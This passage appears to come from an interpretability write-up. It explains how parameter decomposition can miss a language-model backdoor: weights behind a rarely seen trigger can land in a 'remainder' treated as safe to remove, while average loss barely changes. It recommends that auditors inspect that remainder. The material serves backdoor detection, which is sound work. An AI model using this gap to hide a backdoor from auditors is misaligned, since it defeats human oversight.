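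Parameter decomposition splits the weights themselves into parts, but it doesn't offer this kind of guarantee because it learns which parts are important from a sample of text. If a backdoor's trigger never appears in that text, the method can treat the weights behind the backdoor as unimportant everywhere. It can even leave them out of all the parts, because whatever the parts don't cover goes into a remainder that is treated as always safe to remove.

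Bushnaq and colleagues found that removing the remainder from their language model raised its average loss only from 2.71 to 2.72. This suggests that the remainder matters little for ordinary text, but a behaviour that appears in one text out of a billion would hardly affect the average. An auditor looking for a backdoor might do well to start with the remainder and the unused parts.
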